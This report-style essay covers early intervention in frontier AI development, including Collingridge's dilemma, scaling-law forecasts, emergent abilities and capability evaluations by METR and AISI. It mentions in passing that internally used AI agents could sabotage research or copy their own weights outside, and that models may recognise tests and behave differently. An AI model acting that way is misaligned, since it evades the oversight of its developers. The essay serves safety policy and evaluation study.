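# Early intervention in AI development: the problems of recognising danger and agreeing to stop

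## What early intervention means and why it is hard

Early intervention in AI development means stopping or slowing work on an AI model before a dangerous system exists or is in wide use. Most of this work happens at frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An intervention can be a pause (a temporary stop to some of the work), a halt (an open-ended stop) or pacing (deliberately slowing the work).

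Early intervention is meant to prevent harm from dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The danger point is the level of capability at which severe harm becomes likely unless people add further safeguards. Nobody knows in advance where that point is, and a test score alone is not enough to locate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a model's effects depend on the tools it can use, the authority people give it and the safeguards around it, as well as on its ability. A model of average ability that controls a power grid could do more damage than a much more capable one that only answers questions.

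### How a frontier model comes to be

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes how leading AI systems are built. A developer needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, in data centres that it owns or rents. Its staff collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. The developer then pre-trains the model, which is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. For weeks or months, computers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and correct the weights when the output is wrong. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

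Pre-training yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. In post-training, developers refine it with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until the model does what they want. They then build a system around it by adding a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, web access, and software that lets the model plan and act over many steps.

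Pre-training takes most of the computing, yet Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. An early check for danger at the end of pre-training is therefore done on an unfinished model, which may be able to do much more after months of refinement or once someone connects it to tools.

The first people to use a new AI system work for the company that made it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some never to be released outside the company. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about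 six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners and planned no general release.

Delaney and colleagues also think the internal period has become shorter, but their example is weak. The three weeks they cite for GPT-5 are the time outside testers had with the model, and OpenAI's own staff may well have had it longer. Developers increasingly rely on unreleased models for engineering and AI research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

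### Where the work can still stop

An early intervention point is any stage before wide release at which someone can still stop or slow the work. The table also includes stages after release, for comparison.

| Point | Who could act | What people know by then | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply and data centres | Governments, chip makers, owners of data centres | How much computing a developer could have, but nothing about a particular model | The spread of chips already sold |
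| Approval of a training run | The developer's management; a government, where the law gives it a say | The planned size and cost, and forecasts from earlier models | Very little beyond money already spent |
| Checks during training | The developer's staff; outside testers, if the developer lets them in | Test results for an unfinished model | Any theft of the weights so far |
| Internal use | The developer; regulators, if they hear of it | Tests of a working model and the experience of employees | Work the model has already done, and any leak or attack from inside |
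| Release | The developer; regulators | The full set of tests before release, but not what the public will do with the model | Publication of the weights; copying of the model's answers |
| After release | The developer, its customers, courts, governments | Real uses and real harms | Harm already done, and copies in other hands |

Controls on computing power are the natural place to start, because pre-training needs so much of it. But Bengio and colleagues describe developments that weaken such controls. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, gaining some of the stronger model's ability without paying to train it. Other developers are learning to spread training over scattered machines. Controls on chips therefore constrain whoever is trying to build the most capable model more than they constrain those who follow.

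The stages in the middle rows have received less attention than release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by an organisation that tests frontier models, objects to safety policies that centre on testing before public release. Such testing suits cars and children's toys, where the main risk is to the customer. But an AI agent used inside the company could sabotage research there or copy its own weights to outside machines, and problems could start even during training. The paper compares AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which the law requires strong security long before anyone uses the product.

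Lawmakers have begun to address the risks of developers using their own models internally. Delaney and colleagues review California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on it every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A European code of practice also covers internal use, though less explicitly. The two state laws set no minimum standard for a developer's plan, so a regulator may learn that a company sees a risk without there being any agreed level at which that risk is too great.

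*Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build and demand guarantees of safety before development starts. It argues that a dangerous model is already a hazard inside the laboratory, whether its makers built it by accident or for safety research, because someone may steal or leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. But governments would have no model to test at this stage, so any list of forbidden systems has to rest on prediction.

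A developer's ability to intervene after release depends largely on how it releases the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, restricted access and hosted access among the options. With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer controls and users send it requests, so the developer can change the model or withdraw it. If the developer instead publishes the weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved, and the developer cannot recall it. Theft of the weights has the same effect and can happen weeks or months before release.

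### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

With each row down the table, people know more and can do less. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described this pattern in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. In his words, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time a technology's effects are plain, too much depends on it for change to be easy. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. The mismatch is severe in AI, where, as Bengio and colleagues observe, the best systems improve markedly from month to month while a major law usually takes years.

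AI fits the second half of the dilemma reasonably well. Nearly a billion people use general-purpose AI systems, and a small number of models underlie applications in health care, finance and education. Withdrawing or repairing one of those models would disrupt many people who had no part in building it.

The first half of the dilemma, that early action is easy, fits frontier AI less well. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, describes the dilemma as a choice between early action, which is easy but uncertain, and delay, which brings clarity but makes action harder. Stopping a frontier model early is easy only in the technical sense that nobody has to switch on the machines. Even when a model is new, the industry that makes it is already entrenched. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and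 a company that holds back risks losing its market to a less cautious rival.

Copying also changes the late stage. Collingridge warned that late control is expensive, difficult and slow, but once copies of a model's weights are in circulation, it may be impossible. A hosted model is in one respect easier to govern than a factory or a motorway, because its developer can switch it off quickly if willing to cut off its customers.

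The usual account of how societies control technology fits internal use of AI least well. In that account, a technology spreads, people notice its effects, and then they argue about how to control it. A frontier model could do severe harm while only its developer is using it, when the public may not know it exists and so has no experience of it to learn from. The first people to see the warning signs would be employees of a company with strong commercial reasons to continue.

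Collingridge did not think his dilemma hopeless. He recommended trial and error on a manageable scale, with decisions kept flexible and the harm from mistakes kept small, so that people could correct course as they learned. Releasing a model gradually through hosted access more or less follows this advice. The advice fails when a single mistake is permanent, which is why the theft or publication of a dangerous model's weights matters so much.

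Bengio and colleagues call their version of the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too soon, they write, risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", and those who wait for firm proof may leave the public unprotected against serious harm. Collingridge saw ignorance as the main problem with acting early. Bengio and colleagues add that acting early can also do damage, by fixing in place a rule that does not work. For example, a rule that counts only the computing used in training may become less effective as developers use more computing to generate the model's answers.

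This shortage of evidence is partly due to developers keeping to themselves much of what they know about their training data, what went wrong in training and how their models did in internal tests. More disclosure would help outsiders without requiring anyone to stop. But it would not be enough, because the tests are an unreliable guide to what a model will do in real use.

One of the two errors can also be worse than the other, depending on the case. A legislature can repeal a poor rule, with effort, but nobody can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a reason to lean towards acting early when the possible harm is both severe and permanent. The reason is much weaker when the harm is modest or the developer can reverse it, and someone still has to work out which case a new model belongs to.

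### Recognition and coordination

Even if the evidence dilemma were resolved and everyone knew when to stop, that knowledge alone would not make anyone stop. The recognition problem is to tell whether the danger point is near, and the coordination problem is to get rival developers, and the states behind them, to stop together. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, though they add that the steps can overlap and that an automatic limit can act before anyone understands the problem. The sequence can fail at the decision even when the earlier steps have gone well. For example, they say that an organisation may recognise a risk and deploy anyway because it expects its competitors to proceed.

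Early intervention requires developers both to recognise a danger and to coordinate on stopping. Suppose two companies are each training a model that will be able to break into hospital networks without help. Tests at both companies detect the ability, and both managements believe the results, but they release their models anyway because neither trusts the other to hold back. Now suppose the companies have a binding agreement to stop as soon as tests detect the ability, with inspectors in both buildings, but the test misses it. Both companies keep the agreement and still pass the danger point, leaving the hospitals no safer than in the first case.

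States can be in the same position as the companies. Bengio and colleagues note that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that would slow its own developers if it thinks other countries are not taking comparable steps.

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of such rivalry. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

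A trigger is a measurable condition, set in advance, that should lead to a pause or new safeguards, such as a particular result on a test of an AI system's ability to attack computer networks. It is useful only if it is met before the system becomes dangerous, so developers have to recognise the danger early enough. Rivals also have to accept the same trigger and have a way to check that the others are complying with it, which is called verification.

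## Predicting dangerous capabilities before a model is trained

Anyone who wants to stop a dangerous training run before it starts has to rely on a forecast. Developers can already forecast a model's average error well. This error falls along a smooth curve as they increase the model's size, training data and training computation, so they can estimate a large model's error from the errors of several small ones. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws.

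### What scaling laws predict

During pre-training, a model works through text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its average error, or loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Another name for the loss is log-perplexity. In its simplest form, a scaling law is the equation

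L = a / C^b

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing that goes into training, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of small models. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 11% again. Nothing on the curve marks a danger point.

Predicting a larger model's loss helps a developer decide whether the model is worth the money, but it is much less useful for judging whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network. The loss is an average over a great deal of text, and only a few tokens in that text depend on any one skill, so a model could become much better at finding software flaws while its loss hardly changed.

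In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its models' losses on a fixed set of company code. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in written steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models showed what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.8 means that the probability the model typically gave the right token rose from about 37% to about 45%. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted from that change that the later models would be good at attacking computer networks, and Pachocki writes that this was not clear beforehand. He expects more new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety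 Limits*, he also said that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported that some abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, appear suddenly as models grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger ones do. Typically, the smaller models score no better than chance on a task, and beyond a certain size the scores rise well above it. If this is right, a developer could test a series of small models for an ability, find no sign of it, and then train a larger model that has it.

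Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Some common measures give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. A model that adds two long numbers and gets nine digits out of ten right scores zero, the same as a model that gets every digit wrong. With a finer measure, such as the probability the model gives to each correct token, the same models improve smoothly.

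Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They took three tasks in which models write out an answer and scored the answers with several measures that give partial credit. The jump remained under every measure, so they concluded that strict scoring could not fully explain it.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected that some of the smooth measures do not measure the ability in question. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts 100% on the first option scores 1.5 on average, and a model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second score is twice as good, though neither model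 does better than chance at picking the right answer. Du and colleagues found that, even under continuous measures, some abilities appeared only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

Others doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the abilities to a model's memory, its knowledge of language and its skill at learning from examples in the prompt. By their account, whether an ability appears depends partly on how the tester writes the prompt.

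*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should be called emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. For early intervention, the answer matters less than which measure more closely reflects the harm.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task has 50 steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The model's chance of finishing the task is its chance of getting a single step right, raised to the 50th power.

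| Reliability per step | Mistakes per 100 steps | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 8% |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 28% |
| 99% | 1 | 60% |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 78% |

Suppose a model's success rate on each step of a 50-step attack rises steadily from 90% to 99%. Measured over the whole attack, the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Both measurements are correct, but success on the whole task is often the better guide to danger, because an attacker who completes only 45 of the steps may not get the data or control they wanted.

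The arithmetic also shows how a tester can miss an approaching danger. A model with a 0.5% chance of success will fail ten attempts in a row about 95% of the time, and so look the same as a model without the ability. Halving its mistakes twice more would raise its success rate to 28%.

Testers can get earlier warning by counting the steps a model completes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, does this with "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the average number of steps each model completes and how often it finishes the attack. But counting steps works only if the tester knows them beforehand, and a capable model may find a route that nobody listed. On real tasks, a model that notices a mistake and tries again will also do better than the formula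 predicts, while a model that cannot do one of the steps at all will do worse, because it will fail every time.

### Forecasting particular tasks

Since 2025 several groups have tried to predict scores on particular tasks, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores rose predictably as the loss fell. On other tests, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, or followed no trend that could be extrapolated. Some tests showed what the paper calls breakthrough scaling, in which scores improve along a curve that is hard to extrapolate.

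Small changes in the set-up also altered the results. On one test of common-sense questions, scores went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Lourie and colleagues drew on models from only two projects, and they expect that better methods may remove some of these difficulties. In one case, the trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses were too similar. The 39% therefore reflects the methods of the time rather than a fixed limit on prediction.

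Other groups report more success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy on several popular tests directly from the total number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOP), without first predicting the loss. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also accounts for the amount of text a user supplies with the question. Its predictions held up on models that were not used to fit the formula and whose training compute varied a thousandfold.

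*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a trained neural network to forecast performance instead of a fixed formula. The network's average error was 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. But it uses a model's scores from earlier in training, so it is better suited to forecasting the rest of a training run than to deciding whether to start one.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, reports that well-chosen measures make progress less irregular but do not remove the irregularity entirely. It also reports that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same. A developer that changes its data from one model to the next therefore cannot rely on this relationship.

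All these methods predict scores on existing tests, and they work best when smaller models already show some of the ability. The most worrying capabilities may have no existing test and may not appear in smaller models at all. A method with a low average error can also be badly wrong about a dangerous task.

### What a forecast before training leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of a pre-trained model's capabilities would not show what it could do after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of computing power can perform very differently, because post-training brings out latent abilities. It therefore predicts the best performance developers can reach with a given amount of computing power, rather than the average. This is more useful for safety, since one unusually capable model is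 enough to cause harm. But this upper limit is estimated from existing models, and a new post-training method could raise it.

CFG similarly reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that adding software and tools around a model can give it dangerous capabilities, including manipulation and the ability to attack computer systems. Further training can also remove a model's safeguards for as little as $200. This can make the model more dangerous even if it learns nothing new, because people the developer meant to refuse can then use its existing abilities.

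What a model can do also depends on how much computing it uses when it runs. In its standard cyber tests, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time. In its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million, and it thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that, especially for recent models. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how much its user is willing to spend, and the price of that computing may fall after the forecast.

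Development continues after a developer has a working model, so the model's abilities can change while its name stays the same. AISI tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

### How forecasts have done so far

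AISI's estimates of cyber progress are a good test of prediction because the institute revised them publicly and they were soon checked against newer models. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. For example, with the 2.5-million-token limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

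In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. In May AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

It is harder to say by how much the two new models exceeded them, because AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the models completed nearly all of these. AISI also did not know whether the two models marked a new trend or a single break from the old one. The earlier estimate of 4.7 months did not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out any single model moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A forecaster who had checked the estimate this way could still have been wrong about the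 next model.

AISI then built a much harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no route deliberately left open. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

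The miss is a little less clear than it looks because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test they solved was therefore probably somewhat easier than the one AISI had made its prediction about. It also had no human defenders, and AISI ran it with the models' safeguards switched off. But AISI also underestimated cyber progress more generally in 2026, even though it kept raising its expectations throughout the year, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports.

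The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from panels of experts and experienced forecasters, also found that its panels had underestimated several results of 2026. Other forecasters have overestimated progress. The scenario *AI 2027* gave detailed predictions of rapid progress from 2025 onwards. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Their preliminary figure with data up to July 2026 is about 75%. Forecasters therefore err in both directions, and nobody can correct a forecast simply by assuming that progress will be faster than predicted.

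### General progress and particular dangers

Broad measures of progress have been easier to predict than particular dangers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single capability index, and in 2026 that index stayed close to its earlier trend. Some of this steadiness is expected, because a sudden gain in one field has little effect on an average across many. The index can therefore hide a jump in cyber ability, which is what a government worried about attacks on hospitals most needs to know about.

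A general measure can also miss a change in the pace of progress, as OpenAI's loss figures show. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Yet AISI's cyber horizon was doubling every 4.7 months during the slow period. It grew about ninefold between late 2024 and February 2026, while OpenAI's loss, at the slower rate, would have fallen by less than 0.03. The comparison is rough, because AISI tested models from several companies, but it suggests that much of the cyber progress came from post-training and tools.

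The acceleration in 2026 also shows that even the smoothest measure can depart from its trend. A scaling law relates loss to computing power, but it does not predict how quickly a developer will get more computing power or find better ways to use it. Pachocki attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to AI automating the work. The figures come from one company's code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that loss is hard to compare between developers that use different data and divide text into tokens differently.

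Forecasters who extend a trend must also decide what point on it would be dangerous. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to predict when an automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had relied on METR's time horizons for software tasks, but it was unclear which horizon corresponded to such a system, or whether any did. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, because that is closer to what they want to predict. When the danger is an attack, the same reasoning favours measuring a model's ability to carry out the whole attack over measuring its general ability.

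Suppose a government had decided in late 2025 that cyber ability would become dangerous once AISI's horizon had grown eightfold, which takes three doublings. It would have had 24 months to prepare on the November estimate but about 14 on the February estimate, and later models were ahead of even that schedule. The government could still have used the forecast to decide when to start testing and how often to repeat the tests, if it left a wide margin, but not to show that a model not yet trained would be safe.

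## Detecting dangerous capabilities by testing

Once a developer has a working model, even an unfinished one, testers can check it for dangerous capabilities instead of relying on a forecast. Such a test, called a capability evaluation, can pass a dangerous model (a missed alarm) or flag a harmless one (a false alarm).

### The steps of an evaluation

Testers start from a threat, such as a criminal group using a model to break into a hospital's network. They cannot attack a real hospital, so they give the model a similar task, such as stealing a file from a simulated network.

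Testers next try to bring out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They improve the prompts, add tools, sometimes train the model further, and switch off safeguards that would make it refuse. According to AISI, good elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites tests by METR in which elicitation made much more difference than moving from one model version to another. It argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

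The testers then run the task and score the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this process for software tasks. METR's staff connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Reviewers check whether the model cheated or ran out of tokens, and correct the scores. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

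Finally, someone has to judge what the score means. Developers usually do this by comparing it with the capability levels in their safety framework, a published policy on what the company will do when its models reach those levels. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in the ability to improve AI systems.

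The order of the tests can affect whether a developer detects a dangerous ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a framework under which the developer runs preliminary tests, and runs in-depth tests with full elicitation only if the preliminary tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability. This saves money, but a model that would look dangerous only with full elicitation may never be given the in-depth tests. The review also criticises the framework for not comparing the developer's elicitation with the effort an attacker might make.

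### Why a failure proves less than a success

A single success without cheating is enough to show that a model can steal a file from a simulated hospital network, although a real hospital may have better defences. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had a poor prompt, lacked a tool it needed or been unlucky in every run. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

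Testers may also end a test too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular, another organisation that runs cyber evaluations, gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A trigger set at a 20% success rate would then be met only in the test with the larger budget.

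Low token limits hide a model's ability to do the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. The simulated attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated cyber time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

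A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability, at least with the prompts and tools used, if testers have raised its computing budget until its score stopped rising. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack.

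### A formula for missed alarms

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this one-sided evidence mathematically. In the model, all dangers lie on a single scale, and each AI system has a true danger level. Testers have tests aimed at different levels. A test aimed above the system's true level never detects danger, and a test aimed at or below it may or may not. The testers' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger, so it can be too low but never too high.

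How low it is likely to be depends on the sensitivity of the tests, written r(u), which is the rate at which they detect danger around level u. The chance that the estimate lies at or below some level ŷ is

P(estimate ≤ ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from ŷ up to the true level. The estimate can be that low only if every test between ŷ and the true level misses. If we cut this stretch into very thin slices, the chance of a miss in each slice is 1 minus the sensitivity times the width of the slice. Multiplying all these chances together gives the exponential.

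The formula is simplest when the sensitivity is a constant, k. Suppose a government wants to know when a system crosses a certain threshold, and call the distance by which the system has passed it the overshoot. The chance that the tests have detected the crossing is then

1 − exp(−k × overshoot)

With a sensitivity of k = 0.5, a system two units past the threshold has a 63% chance of having been caught, and the chance reaches 90% at 4.6 units. A government that wants a 90% chance of catching a system before it becomes dangerous would therefore have to set its threshold 4.6 units below the danger point. Doubling the sensitivity would halve that margin.

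Bova and colleagues worked through several cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and the true level rising by one unit each period. The table gives the sensitivities that reproduce their results.

| Tests | Sensitivity | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 2 | Almost zero | 0.5 periods |
| Weaker at every level | 0.5 | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
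| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | 2, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Weaker up to level 6, then very weak | 0.5, then 0.1 | About 40% | 1.27 periods |

The average delay can be misleading. The tests in the last row are worse than those in the second, yet the average delay is shorter because many crossings that testers would have detected late are never detected, and so aren't counted in the average. If the threshold lies above the level where testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%.

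### Late tests and competition

Because tests take time to build, Bova and colleagues also simulated testers who add tests as AI progresses. Testers who spend their whole budget on dangers just beyond current systems fall further behind, because they base each new test on an estimate that is already too low. Testers who spend it all on one distant threshold may detect when AI crosses it, but they see little of the rise towards it, and a government could take the lack of alarming results as a reason to cut the testing budget. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between the two approaches. Starting late makes both harder, since testers must build more in less time and have fewer past results to help them choose what to test.

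In another simulation, competition leads developers to cut spending on new tests as their systems become more valuable. Tests funded early on work well for a while, and the estimate moves closer to the true level. Just past the threshold, the systems outgrow the tests, and the chance of detecting that they have crossed it becomes very small. A government that judged the tests by their past results would have trusted them most shortly before they failed.

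Bova and colleagues take the assumption that developers will cut their spending from earlier models of technology races, in which firms give up safety to be first. They also point to the limited time that leading developers usually give outside testers. The simulation itself does not show that developers will make these cuts. Its numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it hard to work out the sensitivity of any real set of tests, so nobody can use a measured k in the formula to calculate how far a company may have overshot.

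The formula also assumes that failing one test does not change the chance that the system will pass another, but real tests often share a weakness. If a low token limit stops a model from finishing any long task, a hundred long tasks give hardly more warning than one. The true chance of a missed alarm can then be much higher than the formula predicts, even with a large and expensive set of tests.

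### Danger on more than one scale

Bova and colleagues offer only tentative support for putting danger on a single scale. They observe that more severe capabilities are probably harder for AI systems to achieve, and that testers approach them differently. This is plausible within one field. For example, breaking into a well-defended network is harder than breaking into a badly defended one, and a model that can do the first can usually do the second.

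A single danger level is much less plausible across fields. OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 family of models High in two areas and below High in a third, so no single level describes it. Even one kind of misuse can need several measurements. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates a model's dangerous knowledge, its resistance to harmful requests, and the harmfulness of its answers when it does respond. A model may have dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it, or refuse nearly every request but give useful answers to the few that get through. *FUSE* measures these things in different units and argues that adding them together would be meaningless.

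If the formula is applied to each danger separately, the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of dangers. If a model has crossed thresholds for five dangers, and the tests have an independent 90% chance of detecting each crossing, they will detect all five only 59% of the time. Separate scales would also miss dangers that come from a combination of abilities, such as long-term planning together with deception. Bova and colleagues expect these combined dangers to be the greatest risks. The single scale helps show why gaps and delays in testing matter, but it is a poor basis for declaring a particular model safe.

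### When the tests run out

METR's time horizons, like AISI's cyber horizons, are based on how long skilled people take to do each task. METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to that time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, so it cannot locate it for a model that completes every task.

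By early 2026 METR was running short of the first kind of task. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The choice of tasks also affected the estimates for older models. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

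On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate fairly described the evidence, but a government could not use it to determine whether the model's limit was 20 hours or 200 hours.

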